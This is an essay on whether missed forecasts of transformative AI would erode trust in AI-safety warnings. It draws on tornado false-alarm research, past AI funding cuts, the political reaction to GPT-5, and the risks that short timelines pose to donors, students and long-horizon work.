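Funders who all make the same mistake about dates will all waste money, and they may also lose the trust of the people they need to persuade. Many people who worry about AI fear crying wolf. If they warn of transformative AI by 2030 and it arrives in 2036, governments may have stopped listening by the time the warnings matter most.

### The crying-wolf argument

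For this to happen, four things have to be true:

1. The warnings were definite enough to fail.
2. People noticed that they had failed.
3. People blamed those who warned about AI as well as those who sold it.
4. The loss of trust led to weaker action later.

Many of the warnings can't be proved wrong by 2030. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, said in 2023 that AI smarter than people might arrive in 5 to 20 years, a range that runs to 2043. The two best-known public appeals of that year, an open letter asking for a six-month pause and a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction, gave no date. One missed date would also refute very few of the forecasters who gave probabilities.

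Other claims were more definite. Anthropic said publicly that it expected powerful AI by early 2027, and the most famous scenario, AI 2027, has the year in its title. A proposed rule can also look like a failed forecast later. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit, suggested audits and strict security for models trained with more than 10²³ operations, because it thought they might threaten human existence if they were seriously misaligned. GPT-3 had used about that much computing in 2020. The proposal was a precaution rather than a forecast, but someone who has used a harmless model of that size for years is unlikely to care about the difference.

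The usual objection to the second premise is that AI will still be visibly advancing. Even if transformative AI is twenty years away, AI in 2033 will probably impress people and suggest that more progress is coming, so few will ridicule the earlier warnings. That is plausible, but people who have used AI every day for a decade, and found it helpful and mostly harmless, may instead think the warnings sillier than they did at the start.

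People also don't reliably notice progress. Fortune's *Silicon Valley's tone-deaf take on the AI backlash will matter in 2026* (December 2025) described critics and ordinary users who believed either that AI had stalled or that it produced "useless slop". AI was improving quickly at the time, but mostly in coding, mathematics and science, where the average user would not see it.

It is even harder to see when a precaution has worked. Programmers spent more than a decade fixing software that stored years as two digits, and when 1 January 2000 passed quietly, many people decided the scare had been foolish. If companies slow down and transformative AI arrives late as a result, people could dismiss those who asked for the slowdown in the same way.

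When assigning blame, some critics already make little distinction between people who warn about AI and the companies that sell it. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long criticised both, called documents like *AI 2027* "practically marketing materials" for OpenAI and Anthropic, because investors pay more for a company that seems about to build AGI. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, wrote that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. Neither gives much evidence that the warnings, rather than the many customers paying for AI products, made these companies powerful. Poorly supported claims can still affect whom people blame, however.

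A forecaster who was wrong along with the heads of every leading AI company can protect their reputation by saying that the best-informed people all made the same mistake. But shared errors are worse for the field. If every adviser a minister trusted wrongly predicted that advanced AI would arrive by 2029, then in 2031 the minister will have to rely on advisers who have lost credibility or on people who thought the danger was imaginary.

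Some people worry about AI without expecting AGI soon, and they would help if short timelines proved wrong. Marcus says in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that society should work much harder on AI safety and that even 10 or 20 years isn't a lot of time. A minister could still listen to him in 2031, and would find him more easily if the field treated people with his views as allies now.

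### What happens after false tornado warnings

The fourth premise, that lost trust weakens later action, is the hardest to check for AI. Researchers have studied the same problem in tornado warnings, where the data are much better. About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. This rate doesn't show that the forecasters have poor judgement, because even perfect forecasters would have it if they issued every warning at a 25% chance. People who repeatedly warn of 25% chances in AI should expect the same rate of false alarms.

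Four studies tested whether false alarms make people less likely to respond to warnings. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties in areas of the United States where false alarms were more and less common, controlling for factors such as tornado strength and warning length. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) looked at trust in the National Weather Service. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) interviewed people within a month of a storm about what they had done. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) used four online surveys in the Southeast, where most American tornado deaths occur.

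| Study | Data | What more false alarms went with |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Tornado casualties, 1986 to 2004 | 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries, for an increase of one standard deviation |
| Ripberger and colleagues | Survey of trust and intentions | Less trust, and through it a weaker intention to respond |
| Trainor and colleagues | 804 residents of counties that had had warnings | A lower chance of having taken protective action |
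| Lim and colleagues | 4,162 residents of the Southeast | No detectable difference in protective action |

Simmons and Sutter measured deaths, the outcome that matters most. But nobody recorded who had taken shelter, so something else about the areas with more false alarms could explain part of the difference in deaths. Trainor and colleagues did ask people what they had done, and also found that people responded less where false alarms were more common. Yet they found no link between how common false alarms were in a county and how common its residents thought they were. So if false alarms made people less likely to respond, it wasn't because residents knew how common they were.

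Residents of the Southeast, surveyed in July and August 2016, estimated the false alarm rate just as poorly. On average, 87% or 88% of the warnings in their counties had been false, but they guessed less than 40%. Those who thought false alarms were common were slightly *more* likely to have sheltered or collected supplies. Perhaps people who follow the weather closely both notice false alarms and take warnings seriously.

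The surveys behind this null result could easily have missed an effect, because they mostly compared places with very many false alarms to places with even more. About 30% of the respondents lived in counties where every warning in five years had been false. When Lim and colleagues asked how people would react to a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen next time and 38% said they would second-guess the next warning, but people tend to give flattering answers to questions like this.

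Trainor and colleagues also reviewed earlier research on hurricanes and floods, most of which found no crying-wolf effect. Together, these findings suggest that false alarms probably do some harm, at least with tornadoes, but that people don't stop responding altogether.

The wording of a warning seems to matter too. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports research by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn on warnings of snowstorms and icy roads. People were more likely to trust and follow a warning that included a probability. Lowering the number of false alarms didn't significantly increase compliance, according to Lim and colleagues' summary of the same work. This is encouraging for AI forecasters who publish probabilities, as long as the public hears the probability along with the date.

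Avoiding false alarms has drawbacks too. Since 2012 American forecasters have issued fewer of them, but have also detected a smaller share of tornadoes and given shorter notice. Simmons told The Christian Science Monitor (*Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*) that he still saw merit in reducing false alarms. But in their 2009 study, he and Sutter had estimated that false alarms and warning times affect casualties by about the same amount, so forecasters could not save lives by trading one for the other. Ripberger and colleagues found that missed tornadoes also damage trust. An AI forecaster who is proved wrong in 2030 and then predicts 2060 may therefore lose even more trust if AI arrives in 2036.

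Probably the most important reason to expect AI warnings to lose more trust than weather warnings do is that nobody has seen transformative AI. People in tornado country have seen tornadoes, or at least the damage they do, so a false alarm doesn't make them doubt that tornadoes exist. If the AI forecasts fail, some people will conclude that only the date was wrong, but others will reject the whole idea.

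Most of the other differences also suggest that a missed AI forecast would damage credibility more than a false tornado warning does. Trainor and colleagues note that nobody officially tells residents when a tornado warning was a false alarm. Critics of AI forecasts, however, will publicize a missed date. Tornado warnings also come from a public agency that, unlike AI labs, has nothing to sell. And a tornado warning only asks people to shelter briefly. The respondents in the Southeast reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger. Someone who gave up a doctorate because there seemed to be no time to finish it might not react that way.

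### Failed promises in AI's past

Governments have lost patience with AI before. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council, which paid for much of the country's academic research. He concluded that no part of AI had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. The council then cut its support, and AI research in Britain shrank to a few universities.

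The promises were only part of the cause. They gave Lighthill a standard for judging the field, but he also argued that programs that worked on toy problems failed on real ones because the number of possibilities to search grew far too quickly. This was largely true of the methods of the time. The council had also asked for the review partly because of quarrels among AI researchers in Edinburgh. If those researchers had promised less, they might have kept more goodwill, but they would still have had few results.

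The loss of support lasted about a decade. In 1983 the British government resumed large-scale funding of AI through the Alvey programme, mainly because it feared falling behind Japan. This fear seems to have mattered more than any renewed trust in the researchers. A similar gap after 2030 would still be serious, because a field that lost its funding until 2040 would be unprepared if transformative AI arrived in 2036.

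The same fear of Japan helped prompt the Reagan administration to spend a billion dollars in the 1980s on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which aimed at broad advances in AI and new military abilities. The AI Now Institute says that everyone now regards the programme as a failure, even by its own goals. It draws a lesson for today because the programme, like current AI efforts, relied on more computing power and data instead of new science. But that approach has since worked extremely well, so the programme's main mistake seems to have been expecting results too soon.

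Researchers and governments in both countries had promised benefits, so neither case shows what happens to people who warned of a danger that didn't come when they expected. The closest evidence on that is much more recent.

### The reaction to GPT-5

GPT-5 disappointed many people when OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025. Two days later David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI harmful and "effectively proven wrong". Sam Altman and Eric Schmidt had also played down AGI that summer, so officials could cite people in the industry who seemed to agree with them.

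Sacks mostly disputed how the pessimists expected AI to develop, rather than when. *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports his claim that they had expected one model to improve itself so quickly that it left every rival behind. Instead, he said, several companies kept overtaking one another, cheap open models were nearly as good as the best, and AI still needed people to give it instructions and check its work. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* quotes his admission that "this could change". Krishnan made a simpler version of the argument that was harder to defend.

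The officials called the forecasts wrong after one disappointing product, when hardly any of the forecast dates had passed. Altman and Musk had suggested that AGI might come in 2025, and even that year had almost five months left. GPT-5 was roughly in line with the trend of earlier models, but its name and OpenAI's publicity had led people to expect a leap. The people who worried about the model had done much less to raise expectations.

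The first premise of the crying-wolf argument therefore matters less than it seems, because a forecaster who words every claim carefully can still lose credibility as a result of someone else's advertising.

When Daniel Kokotajlo later pushed his forecast dates further out, Krishnan noticed that too. According to Marcus, Krishnan was angry that he had been "sold a bill of goods". Marcus said that the United States had built its entire national policy around a fantasy, and that AGI would not arrive in Trump's second term. Yet Kokotajlo's new median was 2030, and in 2025 Marcus had estimated that AGI was 8 to 15 years away. Both forecasts would have sounded alarmingly soon a decade earlier. A government that took Marcus's range seriously would still have had plenty of reason to prepare.

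The disappointment's effect on policy is harder to show, because the Trump administration had chosen its direction well before GPT-5. Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on AI safety testing on his first day back in office, in January 2025. That February JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In June the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Trump's allies in Congress also sought a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1 in July, as Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #123* reported.

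In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes the order as an attempt to impose the rule that Congress had refused to pass. The same month, he decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. Mowshowitz called this unwise in *AI #146*, a later issue of his newsletter, because the chips could make up a substantial part of China's shortage of computing power and help China catch up in the race to AGI.

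The timing fits the theory that officials relaxed because they no longer expected AGI soon. A president who thought AGI was two years away might well have hesitated to sell those chips to his main rival. But the order against state laws revived a plan from before GPT-5, and Sacks had long wanted looser controls on chip exports. The disappointment gave these officials a better argument for what they already wanted to do and may have made both decisions easier, but nobody has shown that either would have been different without it.

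The mood changed again in the spring of 2026. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, by a journalist who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, attributes the change to Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding ways to break into software that the government considered it a national security risk. When Anthropic wanted to expand access from roughly 50 companies to 120, the White House objected. The National Security Agency was already using the model to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products.

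Officials then began to discuss reviewing powerful models before release, an idea they had mocked when it was Biden's. By then Sacks had left his post to join the president's council of science advisers. The new early-access agreements followed in May, about nine months after the confident dismissal of August 2025. The voluntary accord followed in September.

This result is fairly reassuring, but it depended on AI continuing to improve. One model's abilities persuaded officials after years of warnings had failed to. If the forecasts had been as wrong as Krishnan thought, Mythos would not have existed in 2026, and officials would have had no such reason to stop dismissing the warnings. The episode is good evidence that officials notice disappointments and blame the people who gave the warnings, even when a company did the overselling. It is much weaker evidence about how long the distrust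 would last if AI did slow down.

The officials were worried about hacking, not about AGI arriving soon. People who warn about AI may therefore regain trust faster by demonstrating a particular danger than by defending their predicted dates for AGI. But they can only demonstrate a danger once AI has the ability that creates it, which may leave very little time to respond.

### Who would pay for a backlash

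People can react to a failed forecast by rejecting the forecasters, repealing rules that depended on it, or turning against what governments and companies did in a hurry. These reactions would hurt different groups.

The rejection of AI safety groups had already begun in 2025. In November, Sacks accused a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of spending a billion dollars to turn the public against AI. He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk and traced much of their money to a few donors. She named Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, as by far the largest donor. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports the organisation's reply that it supported nonpartisan work on the risks and also hoped to see the benefits of AI.

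An accusation like this harms every group, regardless of what it predicted. A university laboratory that never named a date could lose its government contacts along with one that named 2027. The field's reliance on one large funder increases the risk, because an opponent who discredits the funder also casts doubt on everyone it pays. If AI later became dangerous, the public would suffer most, because it would have lost advisers who had studied the problem for years.

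However, public support for regulating AI may not depend much on these groups. Sacks cited polling in which only 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 83% of people in China, and he blamed the donors' propaganda. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs. If he is right, people will still bring these worries to politicians in 2031, whether or not AGI has arrived. But they may ask for rules on hiring software when the greater danger is an AI that its makers can't control.

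Those who warned most loudly seem unlikely to change their minds because of one disappointing model. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, written for MIT Technology Review, reports interviews after the summer of 2025 with Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Helen Toner, Kokotajlo and others, who were still worried. Their persistence was reasonable, since GPT-5 had refuted very little. But an official who thought GPT-5 had proved them wrong probably saw a refusal to admit a mistake. Outsiders could tell persistence from stubbornness more easily if these people said in advance what would change their minds.

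A missed forecast would make an AI rule easier to repeal, especially if the rule's supporters had justified it by saying that AGI was coming by 2028. Opponents would only have to note that 2028 had passed without AGI. The same rule would be harder to attack if its supporters had justified it by what current models can do, since anyone can test whether that is still true. A rule can also be repealed without a failed forecast, as Trump showed when he revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

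When a government repeals a rule, companies that obeyed it have paid for tests and staff that their less careful rivals did without, and next time they may wait to see whether a rule survives before complying. Repeal also harms people the rule protected, such as customers of a bank robbed with the help of a badly tested model. The government may then have to rebuild what it took apart. The United States made new agreements on early access to models about 16 months after revoking Biden's order.

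The most damaging backlash could be anger at hasty decisions. According to a Lawfare critique of Leopold Aschenbrenner's essays, governments can justify almost anything to reach superintelligence first if it seems only a few years away. Its examples were nationalising AI companies, limiting foreign researchers' role, and banning some large models. If AGI then failed to arrive, the government could return the companies to their owners, but many of the foreign researchers would have settled elsewhere. Taxpayers would bear much of the cost, and the next government to propose an emergency measure on AI would find it harder to win support, even if the emergency were real.

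A focus on short timelines would harm some people before any forecast date had passed. The AI Now Institute argues that the race to AGI gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI already in use, and that politicians who expect AGI to transform science may see less need to fund research in the usual way. A plan for 2029 doesn't help someone whom a faulty system wrongly refuses a benefit this year. This harm exists even if the short timelines are right, though it would be easier to defend in that case.

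Companies could also face anger over their promises. Bloomberg Government's opinion piece *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI*, published soon after GPT-5, asked Congress to treat exaggerated claims about AI like any other statement that can move markets. If Congress did so, company heads would have to be more careful about naming dates, and their public forecasts might become more informative.

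Even so, the companies that made the boldest forecasts would probably lose the least credibility. They can talk about their products instead of AGI, as several did in 2025. A market strategist told Goldman that this change was "very healthy", because investors reward results more than distant promises. A safety group has no revenue to point to and depends on persuading people to prepare for a danger nobody has yet seen. In 2031 it would have to persuade officials who remembered being told that the danger would arrive by 2030.

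## Money, careers and long-horizon work at risk

If transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2031, much of what the field spent preparing for short timelines will still be useful, but some of it will be lost for good. An AI safety group that had lost officials' trust by then would still have its staff and research, as long as its donors kept funding it.

### What would remain

| Where the money or time went | What is left in 2035 |
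|---|---|
| Training safety researchers | Most of it, if they can still find work in the field |
| Tools and datasets for testing AI | The methods, though tests designed for the models of 2027 will be too easy |
| New organisations | The staff and their experience, if the income lasts |
| Computing time for experiments | Only the results |
| Projects rushed to meet a 2028 deadline | Little |
| Savings spent early | Only what they bought |
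| Training that people gave up | Nothing, and starting late takes just as long |

Trained people keep their value better than particular findings do. Caleb Watney's *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* gives an example of how quickly advice can go out of date. Two or three years ago, the consensus in AI safety was that models should learn from text that included alignment research, so that they would understand what people wanted from them. The emerging view is the opposite, because the same text can teach a model to evade the safeguards it describes. A paper recommending the old practice has lost most of its value, but the researchers who noticed the problem can go on to work on others.

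Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to plan for larger computing budgets and higher salaries to compete for top talent. Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity. Growth like this could be useful under any timeline, but a group that triples its staff by 2028 and loses half its income in 2030 will have to lay people off. Some of them would probably take their training to AI companies.

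The largest losses may go unrecorded. An auditor in 2031 could list every hurried grant that came to nothing, but not the people who might have become researchers and didn't.

### Donors who own AI shares

The field also depends on a few wealthy donors. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that the foundation's available assets had grown by roughly half since the end of 2023. Tuna said in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that she and Moskovitz were close to giving at a rate that would spend down their wealth. Other donors provided over $200 million, or about a fifth, of what Coefficient directed in 2025.

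A donor whose wealth is in AI companies could lose twice if AI progress stalls, because the shares would fall just when the money had to last longer. For example, a hypothetical $10 billion endowment with 60% in AI shares would shrink to $5.8 billion if those shares lost 70% of their value. If the donor had planned to spend $2 billion a year for five years but now needed the money to last fifteen, the yearly budget would drop to about $390 million, less than a fifth of the plan, ignoring investment returns. The longer period alone would have cut it to about $670 million.

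The usual argument for holding such shares, and a strong one, is that they pay most if AI comes early, when a funder needs money soonest. If the AI shares tripled instead of crashing, the endowment would grow to $22 billion. A donor who had sold half of them beforehand and put the proceeds somewhere safe would have $16 billion after the boom, or $7.9 billion after the crash. Selling therefore costs $6 billion in a boom and saves $2.1 billion in a crash. If the two are equally likely, selling is worthwhile only if a dollar does nearly three times as much good after a crash as after a boom.

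If AI shares crashed, every donor who held them would become poorer at the same time, and good projects would go unfunded. After a boom, those donors would all be rich at once but have little time to hire anyone. A fortune that peaks in the year transformative AI arrives would come too late to pay for training that takes five years. Employees of a private AI company may also be unable to sell their shares until it goes public.

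Share prices also don't follow AI progress exactly. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a forum post from December 2025, predicted a financial collapse far larger than FTX's, though it also said that effective altruist causes would not run out of funding. Its claim that businesses got little financial value from generative AI looks much weaker now, because AI companies' revenue has grown so fast since. But investors can still pay too much for a company with real customers.

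A commenter on the post noted that AI could justify high share prices by making office workers much more productive, without ever doing their whole jobs. The donors would then stay rich even if transformative AI came late. But AI shares might also crash in 2028 while the technology kept improving, as the internet did after the crash of 2000. That would be worse, because a donor who had kept the shares as insurance against early arrival would have little money left and little time to use it.

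Other commenters argued about whether the bet was worth making. One thought that even a 10% chance of transformative AI this decade justified it, since the movement had only a few hundred people and a few hundred million dollars a year, and hardly anyone else was doing effective work on the problem. Another replied that some of the money might otherwise have gone to nuclear disarmament or better international relations. An expected-value calculation can include that loss, but the result depends on how likely transformative AI is *after* this decade and how dangerous the other threats are each year. The bet was also easier to defend when the sums were smaller. Coefficient alone expects to spend far more than a few hundred million dollars on AI safety this year.

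### The grant to GiveWell

Expected AI wealth has begun to affect causes unrelated to AI. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced in July that the funder was raising its commitment for the year from $175 million to $1 billion. The money goes to programmes chosen by GiveWell, which looks for the cheapest ways to save and improve lives in poor countries. GiveWell's grants from all donors came to $418 million in 2025, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026).

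As with its AI grants, Coefficient's main reason was that it expects much more money later and wants charities to be ready for it. It also wants to fund the best opportunities before other donors do. Its expectations had changed within months because much of that money depends on the value of "some extremely volatile assets". It didn't name them, but they are probably shares in AI companies, since Berger expects new donors from the AI boom. Coefficient also said it was quite possible that the money would never arrive, and called the increase a one-off surge.

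AI progress was a secondary reason for Coefficient to spend on global health sooner. If transformative AI goes well, it could make the world so much richer that poor countries need far less charity, so a fixed sum for global health would do more good now than later. This argument gets stronger as timelines shorten, though Coefficient noted that its leaders don't all share the same timelines.

If those timelines are wrong, this grant will still have done most of its good, because a child vaccinated in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2026 is still protected in 2035. But the money will have been spent less efficiently. GiveWell has lowered the standard a programme must meet from 8 to 6 on its own cost-effectiveness scale, so the last dollar it spends now buys about a quarter less than before. If the expected donors never appear, Coefficient could have saved more lives by spreading its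 money over more years.

Charities that had expanded to use the surge in funding would be in more trouble. If GiveWell's grants reached $1 billion this year and then fell back to their 2025 level, the programmes it supports would lose more than half their funding. One grant Coefficient cites is $10.2 million to add iron to flour in India, which GiveWell expects to reach about 30 million people a year at $0.17 each. At that price the grant covers two years, so even a good programme would soon need new funding.

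### Students who changed their plans

A student who expects AGI in three years has reason to question a four-year degree. In *College life with short AGI timelines*, a recent Harvard graduate describes weighing that question. The graduate's median estimate of the time until AGI fell from 20 years in the first year of college to three by the final year, and has since risen to five.

The graduate avoided demanding courses such as operating systems and theoretical statistics, because each would have taken at least a percentage point of the productive time they expected to have left. That calculation depends on the timeline being right. A course that takes 15 hours a week for 14 weeks uses 210 hours, which is about 2% of a five-year career but about a quarter of 1% of a forty-year one. The graduate also designed a special degree with few fixed requirements, and estimates that this freed hundreds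 of hours for AI safety.

The graduate now thinks this went a bit too far and regrets not taking somewhat more advanced statistics, which would help in their current job. That is a fairly small loss, but they would probably have dropped out by the third year if they hadn't needed a degree to stay in the United States. The visa rules therefore also limited how much they would lose if they were wrong about AGI.

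By one graduate's count, about ten students in Boston dropped out or took leave because of AGI over three years, and more than a hundred were considering work on AI safety. One of those who left, Alice Blair, enrolled at MIT in 2023 and told Forbes she worried she might not live to graduate. She became a technical writer at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and has no plans to return, according to Futurism's *AGI In the Sky*.

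Some students are considering dropping out without a job to go to. In *How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI*, a computer science student due to graduate in 2028 wrote about leaving university or switching subject, and noted that a doctorate would take until at least 2031. One commenter strongly discouraged almost anyone from leaving without an excellent alternative. The Harvard graduate tells friends to leave for a full-time job in AI safety but to hesitate if they only plan to study alone and look for work. If AGI comes in 2045, a student who left to study alone may have neither a degree nor the experience a job would have given them.

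These are only a few cases, and people who regret such a choice may be less willing to write about it. There is better data from medicine, where one famous forecast came with advice that a whole profession stop training.

### The advice to stop training radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who read medical scans. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) checked his prediction in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*.

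The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in those ten years, and there is still a shortage. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. Their caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools had made scans faster and cheaper to produce. Hinton has since said he was talking only about analysing images.

Hinton was less wrong about image analysis than people often suggest. His mistake was to base advice about a whole career on a forecast about one task. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* counts over 700 radiology models that American regulators have cleared. But radiologists also advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some perform procedures. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading.

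Some students took the advice seriously. *Growing student interest in radiology amidst AI fears* reports a Canadian survey which found that fear of AI had led 16% of students to drop radiology as their first choice. AuntMinnie's *Fear of AI may be scaring medical students from radiology* describes a survey of 463 students that found nearly the same share, 17%.

But actual American applications to radiology were almost 39% higher in the 2017–2018 round than three years earlier, even though Hinton's warning was recent. *Diversity in radiology* reports that the number of applicants then reached a low of 2,274 in 2019 and a peak of 2,577 in 2021. The clearest fall came between the 2023 and 2026 rounds, when the number of applicants dropped by 15.5%, according to APDR, the association of American radiology programme directors. AI had improved enormously by then, so general news about AI may have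 discouraged more students than Hinton did, though students also choose a specialty for many other reasons.

The fall hardly reduced the number of radiologists in training, because the programmes had more applicants than places. RT Medical's *Match Day Radiology 2026* (2026) reports 1,741 applicants for 1,241 places in diagnostic radiology, 97.6% of which were filled. The students who believed the warning and gave up a well-paid career they wanted have probably lost the most from it so far.

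Patients would have lost far more if the training programmes had obeyed. They offered just under 1,100 places in 2018, so closing for five years would have left the country with more than 5,000 fewer radiologists. Training takes five or six years, so a programme that reopened in 2022 would produce its first new specialists in 2027 or 2028.

This case is a limited guide to other jobs. *Radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs* points out that radiologists face frequent malpractice suits and that some insurers refuse to cover mistakes made by AI. Few such barriers protect programmers. Christoph Herpfer, the economist who supplied the 10% figure, thinks most jobs are reasonably safe in the medium run only if AI doesn't become AGI. The radiologists' success is therefore weak evidence about when AGI will come, but much better evidence that closing a training programme because of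 a forecast can do damage that takes a decade to repair.

### Has anyone cut the slow work?

Several kinds of AI safety work take many years to produce results. A student group may influence someone who becomes a leading researcher ten years later. People who enter politics to work on AI may need just as long to gain real power. Safety research in China depends on relationships that foreigners can't build in a month, and basic theory and new institutions develop slowly almost everywhere.

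The clearest sign of a cut is that Coefficient Giving closed its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance on 25 January 2026, when shorter timelines led its staff to spend more time starting new projects. The call had been open to anyone seeking money for research, training, legal work, international governance and other work. Researchers with slow projects that no grantmaker had thought of now have one fewer way to apply for funding.

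But this was a small cut. Coefficient expected its total giving to AI governance to keep growing in 2026 and thought it would probably open more such calls. First grants under the closed call were also shorter than its subjects suggest, usually lasting only one or two years with the possibility of renewal.

Other slow work has gained funding. Coefficient Giving's call for training and outreach projects on transformative AI was still open in March, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Open call*. Its fund for helping people give effectively and find high-impact careers has nearly three times as much money available this year. Coefficient's grant for Jacob Tsimerman's mathematics institute could support theory that takes years to become useful.

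Coefficient also hired Watney to lead its public policy work and build a team that strengthens institutions. He wants well-tested policies ready for when politicians suddenly need them. The United States, for example, created NASA within a year of the Soviet Union launching Sputnik. Nobody knows when such a moment will come for AI, so he favours measures that help under many timelines. One is to fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation properly, which he estimates would take about $84 million a year. But he thinks institutions may have to fit a decade of trial and error into a few years, so his team is preparing for short timelines as well as long ones.

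Political careers and safety research in China are harder to check because much of that work has no public budget. Rising budgets could also hide a change in priorities. If slow projects fell from a quarter of Coefficient's AI safety budget in 2025 to a tenth in 2026, they would still receive slightly more money. There is little sign that funders have abandoned long-horizon work, but they don't publish the figures that would show whether its share has fallen.

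### What waiting would cost

A funder might prefer to wait until 2030 and start slow projects only if transformative AI hasn't arrived by then. Suppose a programme takes eight years to train specialists, so starting now would have them ready in 2034 and starting in 2030 would have them ready in 2038. Suppose also that transformative AI has a 60% chance of arriving before 2034, a 15% chance of arriving from 2034 to 2038, and a 25% chance of arriving later.

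If a funder starts now, there is a 40% chance that the specialists will be ready before AI arrives. Waiting lowers that chance to 25%, because there is a 15% chance that AI arrives after the specialists could have been ready but before the delayed start has produced them.

The saving from waiting depends on how the 60% is divided. Suppose 35% falls before 2030 and 25% after it. If the programme costs $10 million a year until it finishes or AI arrives, and arrival comes on average in the middle of each period, the expected cost is $54 million if the funder starts now and $34 million if it waits. Waiting therefore cuts the expected cost by 37% and the chance of being ready by 37.5%, so the funder gets almost the same chance of being ready per dollar either way.

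Waiting doesn't improve the odds either. If AI hasn't arrived by 2030, the chance that it still won't have arrived by 2038 is 25% divided by 65%, or about 38%. A funder who thought a 40% chance was too low in 2026 would have the same reason to refuse in 2030, and might never start.

The example also gives no value to half-trained specialists. If AI arrives in 2032, people with six years of an eight-year training could still help, while the funder who waited would have people with only two. Coefficient delayed in a similar way after identifying lead poisoning as a possible priority in 2019, partly to wait for more data and research. Tuna now wishes it had moved faster, because lead irreversibly harms children.

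This does not justify starting every slow project now. If the same money could pay for a quick project that would help whenever AI came, the training programme would have to do at least two and a half times as much good once it was ready.

### Whether AI will do the slow work itself

The best argument for waiting is that AI may soon do much of this work. Suppose that from the start of 2032, AI makes the training programme go four times as fast. If the programme began in 2026, it has two years of work left at the old pace and finishes in mid-2032. If it began in 2030, it has six years left and finishes in mid-2033. Starting four years later then delays the finish by only one year, so a funder who expects this kind of help has much less reason to hurry.

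The argument is strongest for basic theory. AI has already solved nearly all the FrontierMath problems, so a mathematician who spends ten years on a proof may find that a model could have produced it in an afternoon. Tsimerman's institute would still be useful if its members learned to judge which theorems would make AI safer and whether a proof's assumptions are realistic, but it would be a poorer investment if they mainly tried to prove things faster than AI.

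Institutions are harder to speed up. Watney notes that progress in many fields may depend more on real-world experiments than on intelligence, and that AI has little data from which to learn skills such as negotiating. He admits that for three years people have had plausible reasons to expect AI progress to slow, and that progress has continued. But some delays don't come from a lack of intelligence. AI could draft a treaty with China in a minute, but the two governments would still have to trust each other enough to sign it. A new member of Congress would still need years to gain seniority, however good their AI advisers were.

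An AI that can do years of safety research in months may itself be dangerous, or may help its makers build something dangerous within the year. People would have to decide almost immediately whether to trust its results, and anyone able to check them would need to have started training years earlier.

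## Making a plan that works whether AI comes early or late

A fund that has to start training people before it knows when AI will arrive faces much the same problem as a water company choosing the size of a reservoir without knowing how much rain will fall in 2060. Planners call this deep uncertainty. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) uses the term for cases where people don't know, or can't agree on, how actions, consequences and probabilities are related.

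RAND's method for such cases, robust decision making, starts from a plan instead of a forecast. Analysts test the plan against a great many possible futures, find the conditions in which it fails, change it and test it again. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts this with using data to describe a single best-estimate future. A forum post, *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, proposes doing the same for AI policy with thousands of computer-generated scenarios. That would be harder than it is for reservoirs, because engineers know how water behaves, while a model of AI's effects would mostly compound the guesses put into it. But a fund can do a simple version by hand, as British departments can with their five scenarios. It can use this exercise to find what would make its plan fail, and a regret table to see how bad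 the failure would be.

### Work that is useful under most dates

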